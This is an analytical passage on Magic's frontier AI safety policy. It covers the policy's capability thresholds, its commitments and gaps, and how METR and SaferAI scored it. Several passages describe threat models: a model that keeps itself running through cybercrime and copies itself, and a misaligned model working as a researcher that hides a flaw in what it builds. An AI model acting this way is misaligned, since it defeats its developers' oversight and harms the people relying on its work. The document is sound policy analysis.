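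Even the tenfold figure is imprecise, because the threshold does not specify a baseline. Suppose an attack costs $10 million without AI, existing models reduce that to $2 million, and Magic's new model reduces it to $1 million. The new model meets the threshold if the baseline is the cost without AI, but not if it is the cost with existing models, which the new model only halves.

For AI R&D, a model crosses the threshold if it can "effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers" or dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Magic worries that such a model could help spread or strengthen other dangerous capabilities. Magic does not say how much acceleration would be dramatic. Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it in 2025, specified two years' worth of progress in one, or growth of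 roughly a thousandfold.

The threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation covers a model that could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies of itself. Magic assumes that the model has access to its own weights and that someone has prompted it to do this, so a model with this ability counts even if it would never try unprompted or its weights are secure.

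Biological weapons assistance comes last, and Magic includes it only as "potentially" a concern. A model crosses this threshold if its guidance could enable a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent or an expert to make a novel biological threat. The threshold is relevant even to a coding company because general language models learn a good deal of biology from their training text. Programming benchmarks are a poor measure of that knowledge.

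### Promises, possibilities and work left for later

Magic's wording switches between "will" and "may", and much of the content was still to come when it published the policy.

| Subject | What Magic says it will do | What it leaves optional or for later |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Develop detailed tests, with input from experts, before deploying frontier coding models | The tests themselves and the results that would count as crossing a "red-line" |
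| Theft of model weights | Make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, and eventually for states | When protection against states must be in place |
| Access inside Magic | Restrict access to training systems, code and weights | Who keeps access |
| Harmful requests | Train models to refuse them, such as requests for cyberattack code | How reliably they must refuse; Magic lists refusal as a measure it "might employ" |
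| Misuse monitoring | No firm promise | Automatic screening of outputs, possibly including those for its own staff |
| Oversight | Tell the leadership and the Board immediately when a model passes the trigger; report to the Board every quarter | Whether outside advisers take part in the testing |
| Disclosure | Publish the full set of safeguards by the time the policy is fully in place | Any sharing of results with governments or other companies |

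The firmest commitments are procedural. Outsiders with access to the company could check some of them, such as whether the Board receives its quarterly report on the models' scores and on progress with the policy. Magic must also have safeguards in place before it makes a model widely available if evaluations show that the model has a dangerous capability. The safeguard commitments are less firm because they depend on evaluations that did not yet exist.

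Magic rightly puts particular emphasis on protecting the weights, because refusals and monitoring work only while the company controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without monitoring and train the refusals out of it. But Magic promises the stronger security only "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the four areas. By then the weights already exist, and a thief could copy them before the new protections are ready. Good security takes a long time to build, so it would be safer to start at the coding trigger.

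Refusal training will be hard to get right in a coding product. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw often has to reproduce it first, and the code for doing so can look much like an attack. Training the model to refuse more of these requests would hinder attackers but also keep honest customers from doing their work. Magic's policy does not settle which requests the model should refuse, and the company would probably have to rely partly on the monitoring that it has not firmly promised.

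### If a model passes the trigger too soon

Suppose Magic finishes training a new coding model that solves 56% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, and that it has written its evaluation for cyberoffense but not for the other three threats.

The engineers must tell the leadership and the Board immediately. Magic must then stop further model development, because it lacks adequate evaluations, and cannot release the model publicly. The halt has no time limit. If it left the 8,000 H100s that Magic had in 2024 idle for three months, the unused computing would be worth about $35 million at $2 per chip-hour, so Magic has a strong incentive to write the evaluations early.

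It also gives Magic an incentive to read "model development" narrowly. Magic could argue that small experiments on a new architecture don't count, since the trigger clause refers only to "substantial" development. Neither that clause nor the one on halting mentions use inside the company. Magic's engineers could therefore stop training the new model and still use it to write the code for its successor.

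Once all four evaluations are ready, Magic runs them. If the model is below every threshold, development can resume, and Magic can release the model under its expanded policy. If the model instead crosses the red line for cyberoffense, for example, Magic must strengthen its security and put safeguards in place before a wide release. It has to delay or pause development only "in the worst case", until it has mitigated or contained the danger. Magic can therefore judge whether to stop development after a bad result, although a missing evaluation stops it automatically.

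This order makes some sense, because a company may be able to fix a specific danger it has found, but it doesn't know what dangers an untested model poses. However, the automatic halt ends when the evaluations are ready, whatever their results turn out to be.

### Building what the policy warns against

If Steinberger gets the model he wants, it will be able to replace Magic's machine learning researchers, so it will cross the AI R&D threshold in Magic's policy.

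Magic can set out to build something hazardous without contradicting its policy, because it promises only to take strong precautions once a model has the four capabilities, not to avoid them.

The precautions suit the other three threat models better. According to the policy, deployment safeguards "aim to disable dangerous capabilities of our models once detected". Magic can train a model to refuse to write cyberattacks or give advice on pathogens and still have an excellent programming tool, but training it to refuse machine learning research would disable the product.

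Magic could instead keep such a model to itself, behind strong security, which would stop criminals and rival developers from using it. But a model that speeds up AI research would still do so inside Magic, and the company could build much more capable models before it had worked out how to test them. Magic says only that automated monitoring "may" apply to internal use. The excerpts contain no limit on how far a model may help to train its successor, and no indication of who would have to approve it.

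Google DeepMind, which has far more safety staff than Magic, also left this open. It wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that the risks of automated research might require more than security and deployment safeguards, and that it was still looking for the right response. But Magic exists to build this capability, so it had more reason than most to work out the answer first. The expanded policy would be the natural place for that answer, if Magic writes it before its models can do the research.

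### The nuclear comparison and the record since

In its 29 August 2024 post announcing a 100-million-token model, Magic wrote that sufficiently advanced AI deserves "the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry". It said it wanted to be great at cybersecurity and to push for higher regulatory standards, and it was hiring a Head of Security to lead this preparation for models it did not yet have.

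The comparison sets a high standard, because a nuclear plant's operator needs a licence before starting the plant, and outside inspectors check the operator's work. Under Magic's policy, the company writes the tests, runs them and reports the results to its own Board. Outside advisers have a guaranteed say only when Magic wants to change the thresholds or the tests. Regulation could require independent checks, but Magic did not name any law or rule it would support.

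The policy seems to have changed little since. METR's December 2025 edition includes new versions of the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it quotes Magic's main thresholds in the same words as before. If Magic had written the expanded policy by then, METR did not include it. Perhaps none of Magic's models had passed the trigger, in which case the expansion was not yet due. Magic's pretraining results of September 2026 don't show whether any model has passed it, because perplexity can't be converted into a LiveCodeBench score.

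## How outside evaluators judged the policy

Two organisations have compared Magic's policy in detail with those of other developers. METR checked each policy for nine common elements and found seven in Magic's. But researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded how fully each policy spells out its commitments and gave Magic 11%.

Both evaluations covered the same twelve companies, the only ones that had published such a policy. Stelling and colleagues, who carried out the SaferAI study, name six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. So even a company near the bottom of the twelve has done more than several well-known competitors.

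### Seven elements out of nine

In March 2025, METR credited Magic with capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting development, a schedule for evaluations, accountability measures and a procedure for updating the policy. The December 2025 edition credits it with the same seven elements. Magic comes eighth in both editions by a count of METR's entries, though METR itself does not rank the companies. By December, six companies had all nine elements and Amazon had eight, while xAI, Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere had fewer than Magic.

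One missing element is full capability elicitation, a serious effort to find out everything a model can do. Magic plans to train its models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may fail a test of cyberattack skills because it refuses to try, even though a thief could remove the refusals and use those skills. OpenAI deals with this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, but Magic made no similar promise.

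The other missing element is a set of conditions for halting deployment, though METR may have been too strict here. It credits Amazon for promising not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Magic similarly promises to have sufficient protections in place before it publicly releases a model that beats the coding frontier. Magic does not promise to withdraw a model it has already released, but neither does Amazon in the passages METR quotes.

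METR also says that Magic and xAI rely on numerical benchmarks much more than most developers. xAI's benchmarks measure behaviour it wants to prevent. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Magic's benchmark, LiveCodeBench, measures ordinary programming skill, and a score of 50% only determines when the company must start testing for danger. Outsiders could easily check such a score, but they would learn little from it about how dangerous the model is.

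### The threshold for automated research

Magic's threshold for AI R&D is a model that can replace high-level machine learning researchers or dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic and OpenAI each had two thresholds in the policies that METR quoted in December 2025, and the lower one would be reached much earlier than Magic's. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. OpenAI's was a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.

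OpenAI's upper threshold is also more precise than Magic's. One way for a model to cross it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, it would have to take four. Magic gives neither a baseline year nor a rate. A model that did the work of Magic's junior engineers and doubled the company's pace of research might fall above or below the threshold, depending on what Magic considers dramatic.

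Like Magic, Google DeepMind is vague about this. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for "substantially accelerating".

### How SaferAI arrived at 11%

Stelling and colleagues drew their standards from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They turned these into 65 criteria and scored each policy on every one, from 0% for a subject the company does not mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. A score of 25% means the company has partially addressed the subject, with few details. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones, so a company gets more credit for writing "will" than "may". The researchers used only the policy document as evidence. Two of them did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

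The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | Magic | Median | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 12% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 14% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 10% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 11% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

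Magic came tenth, ahead of Naver and Cohere. It scored close to the median on identifying and analysing risks but far below the median on treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring whether they work.

Within a dimension, criteria have different weights. If a criterion makes up a share $w_1$ of its group, the group a share $w_2$ of its dimension, and the dimension a quarter of the total, then raising its score by $\Delta$ raises the overall score by

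$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times w_2 \times w_1 \times \Delta$$

For example, one criterion is whether a company names the people responsible for each risk. It counts for a quarter of the decision-making score, which counts for a quarter of the governance score. Magic scored 0% on this criterion and Microsoft scored 75%. If Magic matched Microsoft on it, Magic's overall score would rise by about 1.2 points.

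### Where Magic gained and lost marks

Magic did best on criteria that reward a clear rule. It scored 50% for how often it evaluates its models, while seven companies scored 10% or less. Magic tests at the end of a training run and reports benchmark scores to its Board every quarter. Anthropic earned full marks by requiring a new assessment after either six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Magic also scored 50% for its rules on whether to proceed with development or release, but most companies scored at least as high.

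Magic also scored 25% for quantitative capability thresholds, and no company scored higher. It shared the top score, again 25%, for having outsiders vet its test methods. The policy requires expert input when Magic designs its evaluations and outside advice when it changes its thresholds or benchmarks.

Security shows most clearly why the overall score is so low. Magic scored 50% for stating that its model weights should be extremely hard for non-state attackers to steal, and eventually for states too, but only 10% for specifying the measures that would achieve this. It promises "robust security controls" and strong authentication, which could describe almost any competent company. Amazon scored 90% for specifying its measures, with nearly three pages of detail that include the encryption standard it uses.

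Magic scored 0% for internal audit and 10% for external audit. It makes its engineers responsible for the coding tests, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers", and promises no independent check on whether it follows the policy. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for external audit by committing to one every year. Magic also scored 0% on protecting staff who report violations. Magic had 23 staff in 2024, and someone who reports a violation may be easy to identify in a company that small, so protection could matter more there than at a large firm.

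Magic scored 5% on assurance processes, which are meant to show that a capable model will not cause harm of its own accord. The median was only 6%, so this is a failure of the whole industry, but it is still a serious gap for a company that wants models to do its research. Magic's policy covers a model that could copy itself if asked, though the safeguards it describes, refusals and output monitoring, mainly address misuse. A misaligned model working as a researcher could cause harm without any malicious user, for instance by hiding a flaw in the system it was helping to build.

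At least one of the low marks, the 10% for reporting to management and the Board, looks too harsh. To score well, a company has to specify what risk information they receive and how often. Magic promises a quarterly report to the Board, and immediate notice when a model passes the coding thresholds. Amazon scored 50% for promising to tell senior leaders when a model crosses a critical threshold. The evaluators may have thought that coding scores didn't count as information about risk. Raising Magic's mark to 50% would add only about a third of a point to its total.

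These details largely explain why METR and SaferAI reached such different results from the same text. METR credits Magic with conditions for halting development because the policy contains some. Stelling and colleagues gave Magic's halting commitments 25%, because a high score requires both a firm pause whenever safeguards fall short and a procedure for withdrawing released models. The two evaluations agree where the policy contains nothing, as on elicitation, where Magic scored 0%.

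### How much weight the scores can bear

The study measures what companies have written, so it could underrate a careful company that writes little. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but reply that they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. They also point out that a company can do less than it promises in writing. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The choice of evidence affects the rankings. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers companies' conduct and research, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Magic has no widely available product and so little public conduct to assess, which means outsiders have to judge it mostly by its policy.

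Another objection is that the standard is unrealistic, since no company reached 35% and the nuclear industry had decades to develop its methods. The standard is deliberately aspirational, but a company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would score 51%. Magic could therefore improve a great deal by copying its competitors. If it named risk owners and specified its security measures as well as Microsoft does, and committed to external audits as firmly as G42 does, its score would rise by about five points to 16%, level with xAI and NVIDIA.

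Magic's size does not explain its low score, though some criteria may favour companies large enough to afford committees and risk officers. Seven of the 65 criteria concern standing bodies or posts, such as an internal audit function or a risk committee of the board, and together they account for about 12% of the total. Without them, Magic would score about 12% instead of 11%. Large companies can also score poorly, as Google DeepMind did on governance, with 11%.

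A better defence of Magic is that its models were still behind the frontier when it wrote the policy, and it meant to add the details later. That earns little credit in the study. G42 also planned to start with simple tests and add thorough ones as its models improved, but it scored 24%. Its policy already described, level by level, much of the security and other safeguards that more dangerous models would need. (SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, as the study discloses.) Magic could have done the same without having a dangerous model.

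Small differences between scores mean little because the evaluators had to judge whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addressed a subject. They published their reasoning so that others could disagree. Some figures also vary within the study. For example, OpenAI's governance score is 35% in the main results and 39% in the appendix. Magic's one-point lead over Naver is therefore meaningless, but the gap between Magic and both Anthropic and OpenAI is far too large for such variations in scoring to explain.

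Anthropic's first-place score of 34% is for a May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with one that, as Stelling and colleagues note, no longer commits it to pause unilaterally. Magic's promise to halt development if its evaluations are not ready does not depend on what competitors do, so on this point the text of its policy is now firmer than Anthropic's.

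### Whether the law requires a policy

Magic wrote its policy voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

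California uses the same revenue figure, counting affiliates, and also requires the developer to have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

There is no public evidence that Magic meets either condition. Money from investors does not count as revenue, and Magic has no widely used product that could bring in more than $500 million a year. The larger of the two training runs it described in September 2026 cost about $4 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Magic may have trained something larger without announcing it. The 8,000 H100s it had in 2024 could have reached the threshold in about a year, but Magic would also need the revenue to count as large.

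Magic's recent work also shows a weakness in thresholds based on computing power. Magic claims to match a leading open model with about a fiftieth of the computation. If that efficiency carries over to larger models, Magic could build a very capable one while staying well below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The revenue condition would also exempt Magic as long as it used the model mainly for its own research instead of selling access.

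California's law covers internal use, which Magic's policy barely addresses. In the passages that METR quotes, a large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law would require Magic to explain publicly how it decides whether a model may help build its successor, but only if Magic qualified as a large developer.
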